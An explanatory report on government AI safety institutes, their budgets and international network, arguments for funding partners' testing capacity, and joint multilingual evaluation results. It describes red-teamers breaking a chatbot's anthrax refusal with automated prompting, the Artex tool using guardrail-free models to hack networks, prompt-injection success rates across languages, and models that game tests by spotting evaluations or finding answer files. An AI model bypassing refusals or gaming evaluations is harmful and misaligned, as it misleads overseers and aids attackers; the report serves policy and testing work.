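# International funding of AI safety evaluation capacity and its dual-use risks

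## What AI evaluation capacity is and which governments have it

AI evaluation capacity is a government's ability to test advanced AI systems and interpret the results. A few governments have it in some depth, but most have little or none. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, but people in every country use them and can be harmed by their misuse. Governments outside the United States and China have to test the models themselves, rely on another government's findings, or trust the developers' claims.

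Since 2023 a number of governments have set up specialist bodies to evaluate AI, usually called AI safety institutes whatever their official titles. Some of them now help other governments set up their own, which raises the question of who should pay for this help and what the payer gains. A *leading state* here means a state whose companies build the most capable models, above all the United States and China. A *partner* is a state that cooperates with a leading state on AI but does not build the most capable models itself. *Assistance* is the money, training, tools, computing power or access that one state or foundation gives to build capacity in another jurisdiction. Assistance is difficult because much of what a tester needs is *dual-use*, meaning that it can be used for protection and other legitimate ends but also for attack or other serious harm.

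### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. The simplest kind is a question set. Testers put a list of questions to a model, and a computer program, often another AI model, grades the answers. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot of this sort on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the company Meta, with general academic knowledge as one of its topics, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

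In a red-teaming exercise, experts attack a system to find its faults. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026 describes four specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the vulnerability. The algorithm is dual-use because it would work just as well for someone who wanted to use the recipe.

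A human uplift study measures whether people perform a task better with access to a model than with the status quo, such as an internet search. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, allow one group a search engine and the other a search engine plus the model, and compare how far each group gets.

Agent tests evaluate AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps without a human directing each one. Testers put the agent in a simulated computer network and see how far it can break in. One British exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The Indian Express reported that by the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

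Producing a test score is easier than knowing whether to trust it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for new evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes how tests can mislead. The model may have seen the questions during training. It may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. It may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A clumsy prompt can also make a model perform much worse than it could. Evaluators counter this with *elicitation*, the methods for drawing out the most that a model can do in a test. For dangerous abilities, poor elicitation is arguably worse than no test, because it can falsely reassure the government.

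### The parts of evaluation capacity

To run and interpret tests like these, a government needs staff, methods, software, computing power, secure facilities and access to the models. Britain's institute has all of these and publishes enough about itself to serve as a detailed example.

Skilled staff are probably the hardest part of evaluation capacity to acquire. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leadership includes former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Pay below the senior level is capped at £145,000 a year, and some recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. London has many researchers who are willing to accept lower pay for a while. A government without such researchers nearby would presumably find hiring harder, even with the same funding.

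Methods and software are easier to share. The British institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers one called Moonshot; both include many public tests. But the published guidance is fairly narrow. The Network restricted its guide to existing, automatically graded tests, reasoning that new evaluators will probably start there. The guide does not cover how to build a new test or interpret results, and it refers readers to other publications for agent tests and uplift studies. A newcomer can learn from it how to run a question set competently, but not how to do what the red team did with the anthrax prompts. Some of that skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and working beside experts and cannot get from documents alone.

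Large test runs also need a lot of computing power. The British institute has priority access to national computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, far more than most governments could offer their testers.

Evaluators need secure facilities for two reasons. An agent that can run its own code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside. Some test material is also hazardous. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets, along with what they learn about defeating safeguards. Evaluators who follow that advice need secure storage for this material.

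The last requirement is access to models. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model* such as Llama, because its developer has published the parameters. For other models, the developer decides who gets access and how much. Serious testing often requires *pre-deployment access*, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, or a *safeguards-off model*, a version without its usual refusals and filters. Britain gets pre-deployment access through its relations with the companies, and in April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Aid can pay for salaries, computers and secure rooms, but it cannot buy the consent of a developer or its home government.

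A small government does not need to match the UK's evaluation capacity. INESIA, France's evaluation institute, advises evaluators with few resources to first settle which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. A ministry choosing a chatbot for its tax office needs much less capacity than a country worried that AI could help someone make anthrax.

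### Testing, oversight and general AI capacity

*Oversight capacity* is a state's ability to act on evaluation results through law, regulators, procurement or incident response. A state can have it without having evaluation capacity. For example, a country might pass a strict AI law, with large fines and a power to ban dangerous models, but employ no testers. Its regulator could act against a dangerous model but could not find out for itself whether a model is dangerous. It would depend on the developer's test reports or on what a friendly government chose to share.

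Laws that require developers to test properly and hand over the results can partly make up for this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But governments still need officials who can tell a valid evaluation from a flattering one, and that takes much the same expertise as running one.

The EU's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act, and the European Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute as well. In 2024, more than 100 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. By contrast, 81 days after its own start, the British body had hired people with over 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI laboratories. The Centre's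 comparison covers only the Office's first months. The Safety Unit has since contributed to a series of posts on good evaluation practice, alongside France and Singapore, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry.

Britain has the opposite problem. Its institute can break a model's safeguards in an afternoon but has no regulatory power to make the company fix them. It also gets no information about how the top models are trained and built. So far, the companies have mostly cooperated voluntarily.

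General AI capacity-building is a third category, which covers data centres, chip design and skills training for workers, and it receives much more money. For Britain's autumn 2026 budget package, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute alongside £18 million for an academy of chip design and £30 million for local partnerships that will, among other things, teach workers AI skills. Only the Institute's money pays for testing. Computing power is harder to classify because the same machines can train a weather model and run evaluations, so a data centre adds to evaluation capacity only to the extent that testers get time on it. A large sum announced as aid for "AI capacity" may therefore include no money for testers.

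### How the institutes and their Network arose

The first AI safety institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, heard the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe how fast their systems were improving. His government set up a taskforce on the most advanced models that spring. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, he announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. The United States and Japan followed in early 2024. Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had founded in 2022.

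At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, in San Francisco, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. China and India have formed similar institutes but do not belong to the network, so it includes only one of the two leading AI states, the United States.

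The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities in their mission statement: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Under inclusion, they plan to engage countries "at all levels of development" by sharing information and technical tools "where appropriate", which they hope will increase the capacity of a wider range of actors to take part in AI safety. This is the closest these governments have come to a collective promise of assistance. It does not mention money, computing power or access to models, and "where appropriate" leaves each member free to decide what to share and with whom.

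In early 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. A few months later the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026). In September 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

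The United States changed more than its center's name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI abroad and strategic competition with China among the center's areas of focus. A center with those aims may still have reasons to help foreign testers, but they will differ somewhat from its reasons in 2024.

The Network also dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now describe their common work as the science of measurement. Their first product of that kind is a guide for new evaluators, which they completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

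### Budgets and staff

DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the British institute in the financial year 2025/26, then £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30. At the mid-2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the American institute's budget of about $10 million. Press comparisons, such as Mint's, tend to set that $10 million against about £66 million a year, a British figure that is now a year out of date. The £240 million that often appears in the press is the total of the four annual budgets to 2029/30, though it is reported as a separate grant the institute received in 2025.

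Other sources give different totals. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations wrote of an initial £100 million. In May 2026, the Indian Express gave £360 million. That equals the £240 million plus the £120 million in the autumn budget package, but the match must be a coincidence, because the Treasury announced the £120 million five months later. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would pay the £120 million. If the institute received it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

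In the United States, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so the commonly cited $10 million is a maximum. The center received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. A House bill originally proposed $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought was far too little. The version under discussion in late November 2026 would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If Congress passes the bill and then appropriates the money, the two institutes would have roughly equal funding.

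| Body | Public funding | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m a year to 2029/30, plus £120m | Plan of 2025; addition of October 2026, period not stated |
| US center (CAISSI) | Up to $10m a year | Fiscal 2026; bill pending for $100m a year |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Federal budget for 2024–2029 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m | One-off grant of 2022 to the centre that became the institute |
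| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Initial budget of 2024, which also covers enforcing the AI Act |

The last three rows come from the Centre for Future Generations and date from 2024, so they indicate little more than orders of magnitude. The Centre's comparison omits Kenya, the Network's only African member and the member whose position is closest to that of the countries the inclusion promise is meant for.

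Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the US$10 million the American center receives. On paper, the United States, the leading AI power, funds its testers about as well as a middle-sized partner does. This comparison understates American spending a little, because it leaves out whatever the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency spend on testing. All three are part of a taskforce on AI and national security that the US government set up in 2024.

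The American center has lost two leaders since April 2026. The first lost the job within days of getting it that month. His successor resigned, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A foreign government that wanted to learn AI evaluation in 2026 would more naturally have turned to the UK.

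Britain is an odd case because it is both a partner, by the definitions above, and a funder. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and ministers defend their AI spending by saying that the country cannot rely entirely on technology built overseas. As a funder, Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, which has raised over £27 million, part of it from OpenAI and Microsoft, for some 60 research projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Those grants support research on making AI systems behave as intended, so they build testing capacity only indirectly. An agreement that Britain signed with Australia in May 2026 comes closer, since it provides for the two institutes to share information and research findings. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving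 AI security risks* adds that the agreement opens the way to staff exchanges, which is how tacit knowledge tends to spread. Britain can share its own software and lend its own staff, but it cannot grant access to an unreleased American model.

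## Whether leading states gain when partners can test AI systems

The argument that a leading state gains from capable testers abroad depends on three premises, all of which must hold: AI harm that starts or spreads abroad reaches the leading state, partners' testing and oversight reduce that harm, and the leading state's share of the reduction is worth more than it costs. A partner could be excellent at testing, for example, and still protect only its own citizens. Most people who make the argument have the United States in mind, though a Chinese official could make much of the same argument for China.

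### Harm that crosses borders

The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are good evidence that AI harm crosses borders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in such attacks from September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The tool that drew most attention was Artex, a program that connects to almost any language model and uses it to break into computer networks. A Chinese engineer had published it for free that summer, for authorised security testing. By October, hackers had used it against at least nine South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike suspects that the attacks involved a 26-year-old in China, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people, according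 to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

The attacks reached the United States too. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using Artex against government agencies and dozens of sectors worldwide. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a network (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). On 5 December the FBI widened the warning to automated AI attacks in general (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI named no victims, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

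The Hindustan Times article *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* lists recent intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China carried them out using Artex. No American agency has publicly confirmed this, and China rejects it.

This establishes the premise for cyberattacks but not for every AI harm. A tax chatbot that gives wrong advice in Nairobi hurts taxpayers in Kenya and hardly anyone else. The suspected source of the attacks also limits what partners' testing could have prevented, since testers in Seoul could not have stopped an engineer in China from publishing Artex. Partners are relevant mainly as victims and as possible routes for attackers. The FBI found that Artex can map which organisations trust each other, break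 into a weaker supplier and move from there into a larger network. The attackers who compromised ConnectWise, an IT management company, gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. A foreign supplier with a login to an American network could give attackers a similar route, but this is an inference, since none of these reports describes an attacker who reached the United States through a partner's AI system.

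### What partners' testing could have changed

The same attacks are much weaker evidence that testing would have helped. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. The FBI recommended similarly ordinary measures: automatically revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, then having staff review the response. Most victims would probably have gained more from updating their software than from any evaluation of a language model.

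One of the FBI's findings does bear on evaluation. In the copies of Artex it analysed from attackers, the most common models were from the Flash family made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models were capable and cheap, and they showed no visible guardrails when the user described the job as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's consent to find its faults. Even a small institute could have discovered the lack of guardrails by asking the model to attack a practice network, claiming that the owner had agreed, and recording whether the model complied.

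It is less clear what anyone would have done with the result. A partner government can tell the developer, which may or may not act. It can also keep the model out of its ministries and warn its banks, but it cannot take the model back from criminals who have already downloaded it. Artex's developer removed the public version in October, yet modified copies and a commercial edition kept spreading. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet.

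Partners' testing reduces harm only to the extent that someone can act on the results. For a closed model that is the developer, but for most other systems it is the partner's own regulators, ministries and companies. The premise should therefore include partners' capacity for oversight as well as testing.

### Three kinds of public good

A warning about a dangerous model is a public good. One country can use it without using it up, and it is hard to keep the resulting protection from countries that paid nothing. Economists sort public goods by how separate contributions combine:

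- With a *best-shot* good, only the best contribution counts. Once one laboratory has found a cure, a second laboratory with a worse cure adds little.
- With a *summation* good, every contribution adds to the total, as with cuts in carbon emissions.
- With a *weakest-link* good, the least protected place sets the risk for everyone, like the lowest stretch of a dyke around an island.

Testing a closed model held by one company is close to a best-shot good, meaning one whose supply depends on the most successful single effort. The company runs the model on its own servers, so if one tester finds a way to extract a recipe for anthrax, the company can repair the model once for all users. An American is equally safe whether that tester works in London or Washington. If the best testers are already in Washington, a partner's testing helps only when it finds something they missed.

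Summation fits an open-weight model better. A single good test of the original release is still useful to everyone, but people then modify the model, train it further and connect it to tools like Artex, and no single repair reaches all the copies. Testers who divide the versions, languages and tools among themselves will cover more than any one of them could, so each test adds something. Safety also depends partly on the weakest link, because attackers refused by nine cheap and capable models will use a tenth that helps them.

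Local deployment is mostly a weakest-link problem, at least where networks connect. Suppose a Kenyan bank gives an AI agent access to its payment system. The agent uses the bank's settings and data, and customers write to it in Swahili. Tests of the underlying model in Washington reveal little about whether a fraudster could trick this agent. If the bank's systems connect to those of American banks, a weakness in the agent puts those banks at some risk too. Otherwise, the damage mostly stays in Kenya, and the United States gains little beyond goodwill from Kenya's ability to test the agent.

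A partner's testers are therefore most useful to the leading state where its own testers cannot easily work, and least useful on closed models that the leading state already tests well.

### What a second tester is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a second tester might add in the closed-model case. Suppose the leading state's tester catches 60% of dangerous flaws, and a partner sets up a second tester that is equally good. If the two testers' misses are independent, both miss 16% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.4), compared with the 40% that the first tester misses alone.

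Real testers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they read the same papers and often run the same software. Suppose that half of all misses come from shared blind spots. Out of every 100 flaws, the first tester misses 40. The second tester also misses the 20 that fall in the shared blind spots, and it misses eight of the other 20 at its usual 40% rate. Together the testers miss 28% of the flaws.

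Suppose the chance of such a flaw is 5% a year, and an uncaught flaw would cost the leading state $10 billion. With no testing, the expected loss is $500 million a year. One tester reduces it to $200 million and a second reduces it to $140 million, so the second tester is worth $60 million a year.

More generally, if *s* is the share of misses that come from shared blind spots, the two testers together miss 0.4 × [*s* + 0.4 × (1 − *s*)] of all flaws. The second tester is then worth $120 million × (1 − *s*) a year.

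| Share of misses from shared blind spots | Flaws that both testers miss | Yearly value of the second tester |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | $120m |
| 25% | 22% | $90m |
| 50% | 28% | $60m |
| 75% | 34% | $30m |
| 90% | 37.6% | $12m |
| 100% | 40% | $0 |

If the leading state had to pay for a second tester on the scale of the British institute, at about $80 million a year, it would break even only if shared blind spots caused no more than a third of misses. If the tester cost $10 million, like the American center, the leading state would break even as long as shared blind spots caused no more than about 92% of misses. If the partner pays for its own testers, the leading state mainly gives up staff time and risks leaks, so the third premise is much easier to satisfy.

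These results depend heavily on invented inputs. The example assumes that one flaw causes a $10 billion loss, which would be enormous. All malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, and the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the company more than $260 million directly, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If the loss were $1 billion, the second tester would be worth $6 million a year instead of $60 million. The example also assumes that the developer fixes every flaw that either tester finds. If it fixed only half of them, the $60 million would fall to $30 million.

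The leading state could also get the same protection by improving its own tester. A single tester that caught 72% of flaws would miss 28%, the same share that the two testers miss together. This might well be cheaper for a country that spends as little on testing as the United States does, and it would not require sharing anything sensitive, but it would not help with the Kenyan bank.

The example is also relevant to the objection that foreign testers duplicate work. The Washington think tank CSIS counts avoiding duplication among the main benefits of cooperation. Its paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) argues that institutes can achieve economies of scale by dividing up roles and research. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) agrees that sharing can prevent unnecessary duplication, but warns that too much sharing could produce a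 research "monoculture". In a young field, several institutes should check the same results.

Training a partner can reduce its value as a second tester. Suppose a partner using its own methods catches 40% of flaws, independently of the leading state, and is worth $80 million a year to that state. The leading state then teaches the partner the methods it uses itself. The partner's catch rate rises to 60%, but half of the flaws the leading state misses are now in blind spots the two share. The partner is a better tester but is now worth only $60 million a year to the leading state. This is a reason to help partners develop some methods of their own, even if shared software gets them started faster.

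### Common standards and burdens on companies

Advocates of cooperation also claim gains that do not depend on catching a particular flaw, such as common standards. CSIS argues that if ten jurisdictions each require a company to prove its product safe by a different measure, the cost can be prohibitive and the rules become a barrier to trade. If institutes agreed on definitions and test procedures, governments could set different levels of strictness on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft.

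*Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) makes a more self-interested version of this argument. Foreign rules for the most advanced models fall mostly on American companies, so the United States gains from being involved when other governments work out what to require. Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, wants Washington to use technical exchanges to steer its allies away from rules that would hold back American companies.

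The objection is that capable foreign testers may increase the burden on AI companies in the leading states. Every new institute can ask for early access, documents and engineers' time, and it may find faults that a regulator then acts on. Whether the burden grows probably depends on what the partner government would have done without an institute. The EU passed its AI Act despite a shortage of testers. A government that is going to regulate anyway will probably write more workable rules if its officials understand what tests can show. In a country that had no plans to regulate, a new institute is more likely to mean extra work for the companies.

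Common standards save companies more money if governments accept one another's results. If ten institutes each insist on running the same test, a company saves on preparation but still has to deal with all ten.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is when firms move to wherever the rules are weakest. Governments may then compete to attract them by lowering their standards. Thurnherr argues that institutes make this race to the bottom less likely when they share standards and the evidence behind them.

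According to Thurnherr's summary, arbitrage is also one of four factors that Dennis and co-authors proposed in 2024 for deciding which AI issues to govern internationally. The others are cross-border externalities (harm to people in other countries), interoperability (whether national rules can work together) and uneven governance capacity. An AI system that helps novices make a pathogen scores high on externalities, and many governments lack the staff to test for that capability. A ministry's tax chatbot poses little risk to people in other countries, and each country can reasonably deal with its own. Externalities give the leading state a selfish reason to help, as does interoperability, which benefits its exporters. Uneven capacity only indicates where help is most needed.

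The evidence that leading AI companies would move to escape rules is thin. Knight's European example is Meta and Apple, which had decided by April 2025 not to deploy models in the EU. They withheld products from a market rather than moving to a laxer one. A company that trains the most capable models would find it hard to relocate because it would need enormous computing power and scarce researchers wherever it went. Smaller operators can move more easily. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the autumn attacks partly to illegal resellers of model access, who could work from almost anywhere. Better testing would not stop these resellers, so a partner would need laws and police to enforce them.

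The argument also assumes that the leading state wants strict rules. Knight, for example, wants Washington to keep leaving open-weight models unregulated. A leading state with lighter rules than its partners may gain from regulatory arbitrage, because companies have good reason to stay there.

### Exports and competition

Independent tests might also help the leading state sell its AI abroad. CSIS compares AI safety institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers willingly sign up for its ratings because safety helps sell cars. A foreign buyer would presumably trust a test by its own government more than one by the seller or the seller's government.

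However, tests can put buyers off as well as reassure them. Testing helps whichever exporter has the better product, and exporters do not control the results. American companies' models may resist misuse better than those of some Chinese rivals. Artex also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of the attackers the FBI studied chose Chinese models.

A harder objection is that the leading state may be training future competitors. Thurnherr points out that safety research and capability research are hard to separate, since work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable too. Leaked knowledge or model weights could help a rival state catch up. But a testing institute is very different from an AI company, and even Britain's does not learn how developers build the top models. A partner leaking something to a more capable rival seems a greater danger than the partner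 becoming such a rival itself.

Sharing can also discourage competition. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. Most partners could not build the most capable models anyway, so they have little to offer in such a deal.

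### Checks on rivals' models

Partners can test both the leading state's models and a rival's. Knight argues that working with international partners would help show the relative dangers of Chinese AI, such as DeepSeek-R1's tendency to answer questions about human rights abuses with praise for the Chinese government. A critical finding from Singapore or Kenya would probably persuade other governments more than the same finding from the United States.

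But such tests also reveal how capable the rival's models are, and that information can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, set out when. In their model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each state *i* has a capability *x*ᵢ and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so its performance in the race is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. Its chance of beating state *j* is

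e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a lead in performance leads to victory. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning. With *m* = 10, the same lead gives more than 99%. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s*ᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states.

When states learn each other's capabilities, the effect on safety depends on the gap between them. States that find they are far apart compete less and can take more care over safety, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer on the whole when information is public than when it is private, except when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead settles the race. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. If it is highly decisive, a trusted test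 showing that the United States and China were level could do harm.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, while those behind had stronger reasons to take the risk. Once one competitor had acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do the same. The result suggests that telling a competitor it is behind may not calm it, although participants in a stylised game are a poor stand-in for governments.

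### Whether safer AI invites more risk

CSIS defends AI safety work by comparing it to car brakes, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. CSIS presents this as a benefit, since safety builds confidence and speeds up adoption. The analogy also describes *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe have modelled this effect for AI. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of their model and explains it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, companies choose a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so a company that kept its performance the same would cause less risk. But competition pushes the company along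 the curve to a more powerful and riskier system, which can cancel the whole benefit.

How much a safety improvement reduces risk depends on how close companies already are to the highest performance they can practically reach. If they care little about safety and are already near that limit, they have little room to raise performance in response, so any safety improvement reduces risk. If they have been holding back out of caution, a small improvement may just lead them to pursue higher performance, and only a large one is sure to reduce risk.

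In the model, total risk rises above its original level only if the improvement also applies at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, finds that safety improvements can backfire when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions of a technology. Less hostile competitors hold back from a dangerous version until it is much safer, so an improvement can lead them to start using it. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce risk, and more hostile competitors reach that level sooner. If the United States and China are as hostile as many of their officials suggest, this objection to safety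 work is weaker, though the race itself is more dangerous.

In the two-tester example, a small amount of risk compensation would cancel the gain. The second tester reduces the share of missed flaws from 40% to 28%, which lowers the yearly chance of an uncaught flaw from 2% to 1.4%. If developers relied on the extra testing and released riskier systems, so that the yearly chance of a dangerous flaw rose from 5% to about 7.1%, the chance of an uncaught flaw would return to 2%. But unlike the safety breakthroughs in these models, testing can also reveal flaws a developer did not know about, which gives it a reason to delay a release. Whether a second tester makes companies bolder therefore depends partly on what it finds.

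## What testing by partner governments has found

The Network's members have run three joint tests of AI models, and Britain's institute has published its own tests of American models. The institutes learned a good deal about how to test from the joint exercises, but little about the newest models. The British tests are stronger evidence that a partner can learn something a leading state would want to know.

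### Three scores for one model

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The model solved 96.4% of the problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. To find out why the scores differed, the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, and had extracted its final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

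The original Singaporean score looked plausible, and a team working alone might well have published it. Comparing results showed that the score reflected a mistake in the testing rather than a flaw in the model.

The teams also deliberately varied their prompts. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British team gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time tuning the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, the basic prompt would have made the model look safer than it was. But a single institute could have learned this by running the test twice with different prompts.

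The American team ran the last test alone, in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but the team gave all its worked examples in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in the run-up to February 2025, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States did not.

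*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the method. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 requests involving private information, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the set into nine other languages, some only in part, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Human annotators then checked those judgments and made the final decision.

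On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, by at most about 10 to 15 points. The gap was much wider for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips in instructions that conflict with the developer's. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. But on privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

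The judge model was less reliable than the averages suggest. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Japan published a fuller breakdown for 400 prompts put to both models. The annotators found 111 unacceptable answers, and the judge had passed 59 of them. Often the judge passed an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the harmful details followed. The judge is a poor screen because it missed more than half of the unacceptable answers, although the Japanese team thought it promising for screening because it raised no false alarms.

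These figures come from a single run per language, and some languages had only one annotator. Annotators could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. If that swayed them, the true rate of disagreement is probably higher.

### Agents, fraud and private data

The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the same three leaders. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information.

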